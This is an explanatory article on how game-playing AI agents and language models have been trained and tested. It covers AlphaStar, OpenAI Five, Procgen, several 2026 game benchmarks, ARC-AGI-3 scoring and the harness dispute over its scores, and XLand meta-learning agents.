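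DreamerV3's best-known result came from Minecraft, a game of mining and building in a randomly generated 3D world. To get a diamond, a player has to gather materials and craft a series of tools in the right order. People who know the game need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch, with no human play to copy. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) points out that it did so only occasionally, possibly because the agent's memory fades over long tasks. That explanation supports the paper's own proposal to replace the memory, but it is consistent with the length of the task.

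Dreamer trained a separate world model for each domain, so what it learned in Minecraft did not carry over to the others. The DreamerV3 paper leaves "learning a single world model across domains" to future research.

### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

By 2019, both companies had moved on to games that people play professionally. In Dota 2, two teams of five compete, and each player controls a character called a hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents OpenAI Five, a team of agents that OpenAI trained together using proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO adjusts an agent's behaviour directly, making actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse. It also limits how far a single update can shift these probabilities. OpenAI Five beat a professional team and 99.4% of its online opponents.

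Those figures come from *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), a paper by OpenAI's competitors at DeepMind. The paper also notes that OpenAI had simplified some of the rules, allowed only certain heroes, written parts of the behaviour by hand and designed the rewards itself. Unlike a human player, OpenAI Five also didn't have to view the game through a camera. The play is still impressive, but a good deal of human knowledge about Dota 2 went into the system.

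DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, seeing only what their own units can see. An agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, too many to learn the game by trial and error alone. For example, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will lose if it builds aircraft and handles them clumsily. It would need thousands of well-chosen actions in a row to discover that aircraft are worth having.

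Vinyals and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate people by predicting the actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. This alone put it above 84% of human players. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A penalty kept the agent's behaviour close to that of the imitating version, and in some games the agent earned a bonus for following an opening taken from a human game.

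To see how much each part mattered, the team repeated a smaller version of the training with one map and one of the game's three playable races. They rated the results on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
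| The same, with openings from human games | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning without human data did worse than StarCraft II's built-in "very easy" bot, which rates 418. AlphaZero had succeeded without human games, but that evidently depended on features of board games that StarCraft II lacks, such as a far smaller choice of moves and a full view of the board.

Ordinary self-play also caused problems, because strategies in StarCraft II can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that trains only against its latest version may forget how to beat an older one. An agent trained this way won only 46% of its games against the past version it did worst against, compared with 71% for an agent that also practised against past versions. Vinyals and colleagues built a league of 12 learning agents, with three main agents, one for each race. The other nine, called exploiters,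 were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, which the main agents then learned to fix.

After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official European server. It played anonymously through a camera view and was limited to 22 actions in five seconds. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that ranked matches don't show how it would perform against someone who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

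### How much play the agents needed

Simulated games run in parallel, so training times in days are shorter than the total time the agents spent playing. The table converts their experience into the time it would take to play continuously at normal speed.

| Agent | Training | Play at normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| DQN (2013) | Seven Atari games, one network each | 2 to 8 days per game |
| Agent57 | 57 Atari games, one network each | Up to 2.6 years for 51 games, 41 years for Skiing |
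| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 with a limited set of heroes | Tens of thousands of years |
| AlphaStar, first version | StarCraft II, one race and one map | Up to 200 years per agent |
| AlphaStar, final version | StarCraft II, all three races | Perhaps 1,900 years per agent |

The Atari rows convert frames to time at 60 frames a second. DQN has a range because its ten million frames may or may not include those the agent skipped. The 200-year figure comes from DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which reports on the version that beat two professionals 5–0 each. The last figure is a rough estimate. Each agent in the final league played 16,000 matches at once for 44 days, or about 1,900 years of play if the matches ran at normal speed.

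The human expert in the DQN study had played each game for around two hours. Someone who played StarCraft II for eight hours a day over ten years would accumulate a little over three years of continuous play, about a sixtieth of what the first AlphaStar had. AlphaStar had also been trained on more human games than anyone could watch. In Skiing, the human benchmark is 92% of the way from random play to the best possible score, so the level that Agent57 took 41 years of play to reach is close to perfect, though a person had reached it through normal play.

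Kumaran and Hassabis note that a newcomer to Breakout already knows how a ball bounces off a wall. Counting only the two hours at the console therefore makes people look like faster learners than they are. But a general agent should be able to use what it has learned elsewhere, and these agents had no earlier experience to draw on.

The amount of play that agents need has also fallen. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares Agent57's scores after 90 billion frames with those of a later agent, MEME, after 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. MEME scored higher in Asterix and Bowling but only a sixth as high in Alien. The Atari 100K benchmark allows only about two hours of play per game, roughly what the human expert had.

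Computing cost is the main limit on running a thousand years of play in a simulator. A robot can't practise like that, because somebody has to keep it safe, reset the scene after each attempt and supply the reward. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* therefore trains its agent, Dreamer 4, on the diamond task from a fixed set of recordings, without letting it play the game.

### Small changes to the game

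A high score can't show whether an agent understands a game or has learned responses that happen to fit it. Mnih and colleagues mention an earlier method that evolved networks to play Atari games and relied on finding a fixed sequence of moves that exploited a flaw in the game. They made their own agent take a random action 5% of the time during tests, so that a memorised sequence would not work. These random actions disrupt play only mildly, since the game itself stays the same.

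Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained agents on Breakout and tested them on variations of the game without further training. An agent using A3C, a standard method that learns behaviour directly from the screen, failed when the researchers moved the paddle slightly, although the ball, the bricks and the aim of the game stayed the same. This change would hardly affect a person's play. The agent had apparently learned which joystick movement goes with which screen image, and moving the paddle changed the images.

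Kansky and colleagues compared this agent with their own Schema Network, which learns the causal relations among objects in the game and reasons backwards from the goal. The Schema Network learned faster and transferred better to the variations. The comparison somewhat favours it, because a system that works with objects has less to work out than one that works with pixels. The result still shows that a machine could readily handle the variations if it represented the game suitably.

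*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) made such tests systematic with Procgen, a set of 16 simple games with randomly generated levels. The layout, artwork and enemy positions vary from level to level, but the rules stay the same. Researchers can train an agent on a fixed number of levels and test it on levels it hasn't seen. If it scores much better on the training levels, it has partly memorised them. With more training levels, memorising gets harder and the gap in scores closes. The number of levels needed to close it measures how readily the agent learns the game itself.

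Agents often needed to train on hundreds or thousands of levels before they could play new ones well. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the commonly used setting as 200 training levels and 25 million steps of play, followed by a test on the full range of levels. Few people would need 200 levels of a simple arcade game to handle the next one. A new game is a much bigger change than a new level, because the rules differ too.

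AlphaStar's final test was also limited to familiar maps. A few weeks before it, the makers of StarCraft II changed the set of official maps. DeepMind didn't retrain the agent and had it play only on the four of the seven maps that remained from the old set. The rules let human players exclude up to three maps too, but the test didn't measure how well AlphaStar would play on unfamiliar ones. In all these experiments, one algorithm could learn many games, but each trained agent had learned to play only its own games, and sometimes only the levels it had practised.

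### The methods as the general product

The developers answered this by saying that their methods were general and that the agents only demonstrated them. DeepMind (2019) expected that AlphaStar's methods "could be applied to many other domains". MuZero and DreamerV3 are the best evidence for this view, since each used the same algorithm for very different tasks. For building AGI, a method that works everywhere may be more useful than an agent that plays a few extra games.

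How far the methods carry over to other problems depends on what they require. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar's imitation stage works only where there are many human demonstrations, and that choosing which features of an opening to copy took knowledge of StarCraft. The reinforcement learning stage needs a reward and an enormous number of attempts. Many problems outside games meet none of these conditions. When a method has to start from zero on every new problem, people also have to transfer it themselves, as they did with AlphaGo's method. Later researchers tried to change that by training one agent across many worlds.

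Developers publish little about how they train frontier models, but the broad outline is known, and parts of it closely resemble AlphaStar's training. A language model first learns to imitate human writing by predicting the next fragment of text. It is then trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on human judgements or automatic checks of its answers. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the model that imitation produced, as AlphaStar's developers did. PPO, which was used to train OpenAI Five, was later used to train language models on human preferences, and related methods are now common for training on mathematics and code.

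Other game-playing methods have mostly not carried over to language models. Published training methods for these models make little use of DQN's approach of learning a value for every action. Specialised systems such as AlphaProof use tree search, but it isn't a standard step in training a chatbot. Self-play also has a limited role, because a maths problem needs someone or something to check the answer rather than an opponent.

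Game researchers also borrowed ideas from language modelling. AlphaStar processes its list of units with the attention mechanism that language models use. It chooses the parts of an action one after another, which Vinyals and colleagues compare to the way a language model produces text.

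## Tests of current models on games they have not seen

Researchers began testing programs on unfamiliar games well before language models could play any. In General Game Playing, which had its own competition by 2005, a program receives the rules of a new game when play begins and must work out a strategy without help from its makers. *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (2026) contrasts this with traditional game AI, which programmers tailor to one game, such as chess or Go. General Video Game AI (GVGAI) applied the idea to arcade-style video games. Its designers wrote the games in a compact description language so they could keep adding games that no contestant had prepared for.

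Many of the strong GVGAI programs were search agents, which try out moves in a simulation of the game before making one. A language model in an unfamiliar game normally has no simulator, so it has to learn from what it reads, what it sees and what happens when it acts.

### A hundred games rebuilt from the charts

*AI GameStore* uses new versions of 100 games from the App Store and Steam, partly because of copyright and partly because the originals might have been in a model's training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each version from a description of the game, and a person played it and asked for corrections until it worked. This took about half an hour per game. The new versions keep the original mechanics but have their own layouts and levels. When 25 people checked ten of them, they rated the similarity to the source game's mechanics at 86 out of 100, compared with 17 for an unrelated game.

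The team recruited 106 people online. Each person played ten of the games once, for two minutes each, so every game had about eleven human players. Seven models played each game three times, with the same two minutes of game time per run. The models can't respond at the speed of a video game, so the harness pauses the game after every second and sends the model a description of the game, recent screenshots and actions, and the model's own notes. The model returns the keys to press in each fifth of the next second. The harness then runs the game for that second and pauses it again, 120 times per run.

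The best model, GPT-5.2, reached 8.5% of the human median (a table in the same paper gives 8.26%). Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly lower, but the differences could be due to chance. Qwen3-VL-32B came last with 4.7%. In 30 to 40% of the games, models scored less than 1% of the human median, which amounts to no progress. In most of the others, they scored between 10% and 30%. They beat the median person only in a handful of easy casual games, where carrying out a simple strategy quickly is enough.

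The overall score is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the root. Suppose a model scores 1, 10 and 1,000 in three games, where 100 is the human median. Its geometric mean is the cube root of 10,000, or about 21.5. Its arithmetic mean is 337, which would make it look more than three times as good as the median person, even though it did very badly in two of the three games. Some games allow very high scores, so an arithmetic mean could mostly reflect performance in one or two of them.

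A single score of 0 would reduce the whole product to 0, so the team counts anything below 1 as 1. That choice strongly affects the overall score. A hypothetical model that failed 35 games completely and scored 25 in each of the other 65 would get 8.1 overall, close to GPT-5.2's 8.5%. Doubling its score in the 65 games would raise the overall score to 12.7, but improving from 1 to 10 in the 35 failed games would raise it to 18. With a minimum of 0.1 instead of 1, its original score would have been 3.6. GPT-5.2's score therefore depends above all on how many games it could not get started on, and does not mean that it typically plays at a twelfth of the human level.

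Three annotators rated how much each game requires each of seven abilities, to see where models fail. Models did worst in games that require memory, planning or working out hidden rules. Among games that depend mainly on one ability, models averaged 15.5% of the human level where that ability was visual, 3.6% where it was planning and 4.2% where it was learning the rules. The planning figure comes from only four games and the rule-learning figure from only three. The evidence on memory is even weaker, because no game depends mainly on memory and its average rating was 0.2 out of 5. There is stronger evidence that models do worse as a game combines more abilities.

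In recordings of a puzzle about sorting coloured liquids, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour one colour onto another, which the game forbids. People make that mistake too, but they soon stop. In recordings of a game based on Angry Birds, the model often fired horizontally, as if there were no gravity, and sometimes fired away from the target.

Slow reactions don't seem to explain the results. When the team counted only games that need little timing, the best models still scored between about 6% and 8%. A better harness might explain part of the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 inside the agent product Claude Code scored 12.5% on the team's ten published games, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 in the standard harness scored 5.9%. But the model changed along with the harness, and ten games is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the lower score runs from 2% to 17%.

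### Three other collections of games

Other teams also found low scores, though they measured slightly different things. *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) describes PlaySuite, the largest of these benchmarks, built from 5,734 independent games. Nearly all come from itch.io, and the rest from PyWeek, a game-writing contest. Few people have written guides to such games, so a model is less likely to have memorised how to win them. The team tested fourteen open models, the largest with about 30 billion parameters, but no proprietary frontier models.

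These games have no common score, so another AI model rates a video of each attempt from 0 (no progress) to 4 (game completed). Entering a new area or raising the game's score earns at least a 2. The best average on the itch.io games was 1.02, by Google's Gemma 4 26B when it was given its last three moves. Without that history, the best model reached at least level 2 in 19.5% of its attempts. The AI judge's rating was within one level of a human rater's in 90% of comparisons, and two human raters were that close in 93%. Agreement within one level is a lenient standard on a five-level scale, but the judge is probably accurate enough to show that most attempts made little progress.

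*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 34 browser games on 170 tasks, such as reaching a target score within 100 actions. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, completed 21.2% of the tasks and on average got 41.9% of the way to the target. A person new to the games completed 55.3% with the same number of actions, and one who had studied the rules and practised completed 77.1%. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because these two people, both computer science postgraduates, were the only human players.

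GameWorld includes Tetris, Pac-Man, Minesweeper and Wordle, and the prompt explains the rules of each game, so it is hardly a test on unseen games. Models still score low. If they struggle with Pac-Man when they know the rules, unfamiliarity can't be the whole reason they fail in other collections of games.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *GVGAI-LLM*, gave the GVGAI games to language models. They translated the rules into plain English and the screen into a grid of text characters. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, won 10% of its attempts across 118 games. The team then ran nine models on six of the games:

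| Player | Aliens | Boulderdash | Escape | RealSokoban | Sokoban | Zelda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 80% | 0% | 44% | 0% | 52% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-r3.2 | 28% | 0% | 60% | 24% | 56% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 0% | 96% | 4% | 68% | 76% |
| olets (search agent) | 100% | 56% | 68% | 0% | 24% | 76% |

Gemini 3 Flash and olets, a past winner of the GVGAI competition, each won 54% of their attempts on average across the six games, but their strengths were quite different. No language model won a single level of Boulderdash, where digging in the wrong order can leave the player trapped by falling boulders. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because olets can simulate its moves in advance, while the language models had no record of their earlier moves. The language models also differed widely from one another. GPT-4o-mini won only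 2% of its attempts, so claims about what language models can do should name the model.

### Pauses, pictures and familiar games

*AI GameStore*, GameWorld, PlaySuite and GVGAI-LLM all stop the game until the model has chosen an action. This lets a tester measure the quality of a model's decisions separately from its speed, but it also removes much of the difficulty of an action game. People finished an *AI GameStore* game in two minutes, while many models needed at least twenty.

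Ouyang and colleagues also tried a version in which the game continues while the model thinks. Two Qwen models took between 2.4 and 6.4 seconds per step and completed about 16% of the tasks, slightly more than when the game paused. This doesn't show that speed is unimportant, because the same 100 actions cover a longer stretch of play without the pause. The team warns against comparing the two versions.

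The form of the input may matter more. Models received text in GVGAI-LLM and screenshots in the other three tests. Ouyang and colleagues note that in BALROG, an earlier benchmark with text and picture versions of six classic games, models did worse with the pictures. Varghese and colleagues describe attempts in which a model misread the screen, clicked in the wrong place or used keys that the game did not support. In one attempt, the model recognised from the instructions that the arrow keys control movement but then repeatedly pressed "d".

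The models tested in PlaySuite did best on average with no record of earlier play, although Gemma 4 26B clearly benefited from having one. Li and colleagues found that a longer record added cost and compounded the models' mistakes without improving results much.

The number of games also limits how reliable a ranking is. When Varghese and colleagues drew 50 games at random from itch.io, the top model on the sample was also the top model on the full collection only 49% of the time. With 200 games, this rose only to 55.5%. Small differences between leading models on 34 or 100 games are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

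Testers also can't be certain that a game is new to a model, because developers don't disclose all their training data. *AI GameStore* keeps 90 of its 100 games private, so models can't have seen their levels, but they may have read about similar games. PlaySuite's games are obscure but public, and Varghese and colleagues accept that they can't rule out contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test material.

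### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions. Its makers at the ARC Prize Foundation follow François Chollet's view that intelligence is about learning efficiently. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of available inputs, which may include directions, a click on a cell and undo. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the player does not know what the objects are, what the inputs do to them or what completes a level. It has to try inputs, see what changes and form a hypothesis. Later levels combine the same mechanics into harder puzzles, so a player who got through the early levels by luck will probably get stuck. The benchmark has 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55 games each, according to *Schema* (2026). ARC Prize runs frontier models on one hidden set, which it calls semi-private,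 and keeps the other for a competition.

The score depends on how many actions a player uses, including those spent on finding out how the game works. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that this total covers both exploring the game and carrying out a plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the human baseline. About 500 members of the public played the games for the first time, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula for a completed level:

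level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the agent took. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores 0.

Each level's score is then weighted by the level's number, so the sixth level counts six times as much as the first. In a six-level game, an agent that completes the first level in as many actions as the human baseline and then gets stuck scores 1/21, or 4.8%. If it takes twice as many actions, it scores 1.2%. An agent's score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed, so very efficient play on the early levels can't make up for unfinished ones. The final result is the average over all games.

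A low score can therefore mean that an agent solved very little or that it solved a lot inefficiently. An ordinary person would also score below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. This estimate is plausible because the baseline excludes people who gave up on a level, and squaring lowers the scores of everyone who was slower than the median.

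*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) notes that only the actions an agent takes in the game count against its score, so it can reason for as long as it likes before each one. This fits Chollet's interest in how much experience a learner needs, but it means that an agent can match a person's score while using far more time and computation. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (November 2026) adds that equal efficiency doesn't prove that a model and a person formed the same concepts.

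### From 0.50% to 62.7%, and 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best score by a frontier model was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of the paper *ARC-AGI-3*. On 24 July, ARC Prize's results page for Claude Opus 5 reported a score of 30.16%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%. These scores are on the semi-private games, so the models could not have memorised the solutions from the public games.

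On the same day, ARC Prize also reported a score of 99.9% for Astra on the same games. The scores differ because the two harnesses give the model different kinds of memory. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. It preserves Astra's private reasoning between moves and replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary, a step known as compaction.

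OpenAI had described the effect in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. Its researchers examined the model's attempts and found that the official harness discarded all private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the explanation.

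| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With its memory intact, Astra does almost equally well at every reasoning setting. In the Standard harness, the setting matters a lot, and Astra does worse with a little reasoning than with none. This may be because a model with private reasoning switched off puts more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the harness keeps, though ARC Prize doesn't offer this explanation. The best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

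ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness treats all companies alike and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI replies that developers train and deploy their models with the memory features on. ARC Prize has the better case for comparing models with each other, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because nobody erased the human testers' thoughts after each move. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses.

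Comparing Provider Adapter scores with Standard harness scores can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also printed, between Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

Besides preserving memory, a harness can turn the grid into a picture or a list of objects, let the model write and run code, or carry out a whole sequence of moves at once. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* points out that the benchmark doesn't specify any of this. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 completed every level and scored 99.95% with the Strands harness. This is a company's figure for its own product, so it deserves less weight than ARC Prize's.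 If it is accurate, the harness also accounts for much of the gap between Opus 5's 30.16% and a near-perfect score.

ARC Prize tested Astra in a harness where it could run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols, then checked its predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, since the human testers had no code interpreter. Competition entries run offline on a single graphics processor for at most nine hours. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* notes that many published results on the public games come from commercial models with no such limits and no standard verification.

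### What Astra did in the games

With the adapter at the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating machines from people, since a model might solve a game but need far more exploration than a person would, but this was wrong for frontier models. ARC Prize now sees something closer to an on-off pattern, in which a model that has understood the mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

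Astra's notes partly explain how it managed this. It turned each scene into a compact code of objects, positions and rules, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". It could then use the rules to plan a sequence of moves in advance. In effect, it built a small symbolic world model while playing, whereas MuZero and Dreamer needed a great deal of training on each game to build theirs.

It is hard to say how unfamiliar the games still were. The semi-private games were hidden, but developers had been able to see the format, the grid and the style of puzzle in the public games since at least March, so a company could have trained a model on thousands of similar games. Nothing in ARC Prize's account suggests that OpenAI did so, but hiding the test games only prevents a model from memorising their solutions, not from practising on games of the same kind.

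ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress but does not claim that it is AGI. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal. In the official set-up, the model receives every frame as text, so it doesn't have to interpret a picture. The games are also turn-based, so it doesn't have to react in real time.

### The Pokémon runs

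Public attempts to complete Pokémon games test models over much longer periods of play. A player has to explore towns and caves, train a team of creatures, win battles and remember what to do next. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed with a vision-only harness, which gives the model pictures of the screen. Strands Agents reports that Claude Fable 5 also finished the game from screenshots.

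OpenAI suspected a problem with the ARC-AGI-3 set-up because a model that could complete a long role-playing game had scored only 7.8% on small puzzles. Later tests showed that the harness was a large part of the reason. But FireRed is also more familiar to models. It came out in 2004, and the internet has many maps and step-by-step guides to it, so a model can know where to go before it sees the first screen. Models have no such help with ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games even with its memory restored.

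A Pokémon run is also a weaker measurement because it is a single public attempt with no agreed limit on time or actions, and the person who runs it can choose the harness. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* says that language models' successes at well-known games often rely on elaborate software built for one game, and that performance drops sharply without it. This software interprets the state of play, manages memory and carries out actions. The criticism applies only partly to the vision-only run, because the model had to read the screen itself.

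OpenAI also cites a more direct example of play on an unseen game, in which the researcher Ethan Mollick showed GPT-5.6 Sol winning a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2. The card game came out after the model's training data ended, so that data could not have included a guide to it. The data could have included a great deal about the first Slay the Spire, however, and one win doesn't show how often the model would win.

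### Learning a new game in human time

Julian Togelius and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper, summarised by NYU Tandon, that AI still can't learn a new video game as a person can. Togelius also co-authored GVGAI-LLM and the 2011 proposal for measuring intelligence through games. The 2026 paper's suggested standard is that an AI should learn a new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without earlier exposure to the game or massive simulation. Togelius and his colleagues consider this far beyond current systems.

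They first note that reinforcement learning agents need huge amounts of practice and that search programs need a fast and accurate simulator. They add that language models play unfamiliar games surprisingly badly because these models learned from text and have little experience of states and actions.

NYU Tandon's summary doesn't name the language models behind that last claim, and the answer depends on them a good deal.

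| Test | Strongest models tested | Does the model know the rules? | What it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI GameStore* | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partly, from a description | Screenshots |
| PlaySuite | Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3-Omni 30B | Only if the developer supplied instructions | Screenshots |
| GameWorld | Gemini 3 Flash Preview, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | Screenshots |
| GVGAI-LLM | Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-r3.2 | Yes | Text |
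| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 | No | Text |

The first four tests support Togelius and his colleagues, but they used models that were either small or no longer the best by September 2026, so their results probably no longer describe frontier models. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than the Opus 4.5 in *AI GameStore*'s main results, scored only 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, and within six months the best Standard score was more than a hundred times higher. Some of that improvement probably carries over to other games, but how much is uncertain, because *AI GameStore* requires a model to read moving pictures and time its actions, and ARC-AGI-3 requires neither.

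Astra learned games without instructions and used fewer actions than most people, so it is no longer generally true that language models play unfamiliar games badly. Its memory features weren't built for one game, since OpenAI also uses them in its ordinary products.

The claim about human time is harder to settle, partly because "time" can mean either experience or hours on the clock. Measured by experience, Astra already learns faster than people in ARC-AGI-3, but the benchmark doesn't score clock time. Astra's best run was also much more expensive, at about $340 for each of the 55 games, compared with the roughly $13 per game that ARC Prize paid its human testers before bonuses.

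The games in these tests are also far too short to meet Togelius's standard. ARC Prize's testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or about ten minutes each, and *AI GameStore* allows two minutes. A new strategy or role-playing game may take a person thirty hours to learn well, and what the player discovers in the first hour can matter in the twentieth. The Pokémon runs last about that long, but people have been documenting that game online for two decades.

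Togelius and his colleagues describe computer programming as a kind of game with clear rules, definite goals and quick feedback, which models have mastered because they trained on so much of it. This may help explain why Astra did so well. A turn-based puzzle on a text grid with fixed rules resembles programming more than it resembles Angry Birds, and Astra played it by writing down rules in something close to code. A stricter test of the researchers' claim would give a model like Astra a newly released commercial game, with only the screen and the controls, for the same thirty hours a person would get.

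## Training across many games and generated worlds, and whether it transfers

An agent trained on one game can succeed with habits that fit only that game. The Breakout agent, for example, played well only until the paddle was moved. One remedy is to train an agent on so many different games that no fixed habit works in all of them. The agent then does best by working out what the current game requires and acting on it. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

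Suppose a reward lies behind the left door in half of all games and behind the right door in the other half, and the agent gets five tries at each game. Always going left earns 2.5 rewards per game on average. An agent that goes left first, remembers the result and switches if it found nothing earns five rewards in half the games and four in the rest, or 4.5 on average. Over many games, reinforcement learning therefore favours the agent that uses its memory, although nobody programmed it to experiment. If the reward were always on the left, the agent would have no reason to learn this.

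### XLand

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) describes a large-scale attempt at this. The team built XLand, a 3D world in which software generates the games. Each task combines a landscape, a goal for every player and up to two other players. The landscape contains cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. The software builds goals from simple relations, such as being near something, holding it or seeing it, and joins them with "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the opponent, and the other's is not to be seen. A game lasts two minutes, or 900 steps, and a player earns a reward of 1 for each step on which its goal is met. The agent sees the scene from its own position and knows only its own goal.

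Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn much from, so the software filters them. The agent and a control player that acts at random each play every proposed task ten times. The task enters training only if the agent usually beats the control player, does not already score highly, and the control player does badly. One possible setting requires the agent to beat the control player by at least 2 points in all ten attempts without ever scoring above 450. As the agent improves, its old tasks become too easy to pass the filter and harder ones start to pass, which creates a curriculum without anyone having to write it. Stooke and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks did not produce a generally capable agent.

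After training on 700,000 games, the agent scored in every held-out test task that a person could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. This is a lenient standard, since the agent only had to meet the goal for one step out of 900 to score. When it didn't know how to meet a goal, it often moved objects around until it recognised that the goal had been met. About 30 minutes of further training on a new task could greatly raise its score, whereas an agent trained from scratch often failed completely.

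### Learning hidden rules in a few trials

The rules of the first XLand never changed, so an agent could learn them once. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, added rules that differ from task to task. One rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube and a black cube appear. The software can hide all or part of a rule, so the player has to discover it by experiment. With these rules, XLand has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

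The team's agent, AdA, plays the same task several times in a row. Each trial lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, after which the world resets but AdA keeps its memory. The network doesn't change during tests, so any improvement between trials has to come from what AdA remembers. In one task, combining the wrong pair of objects makes them disappear, and the player can no longer succeed in that trial. AdA tries different combinations in the early trials, and once it has found the right one, it makes that combination faster in later trials.

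AdA scored higher with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. It kept improving up to 13 trials, although it had never trained with more than six. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved at least as steeply as human players, especially over the first few trials. The absolute scores are less comparable, because the human players complained of lag. People could solve some tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that requires using one object as a tool to move another. That situation is extremely rare in XLand's random tasks, so AdA had hardly practised it.

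The team changed one part of the training at a time to find out which parts mattered. AdA did much worse when it trained on random tasks than when software chose the tasks on which AdA seemed to have the most room to improve. Networks that can look back at particular past moments managed to adapt, but a simple recurrent network, an older kind of memory, did not. Raising the number of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion also improved the results, and larger networks gained more from the increase.

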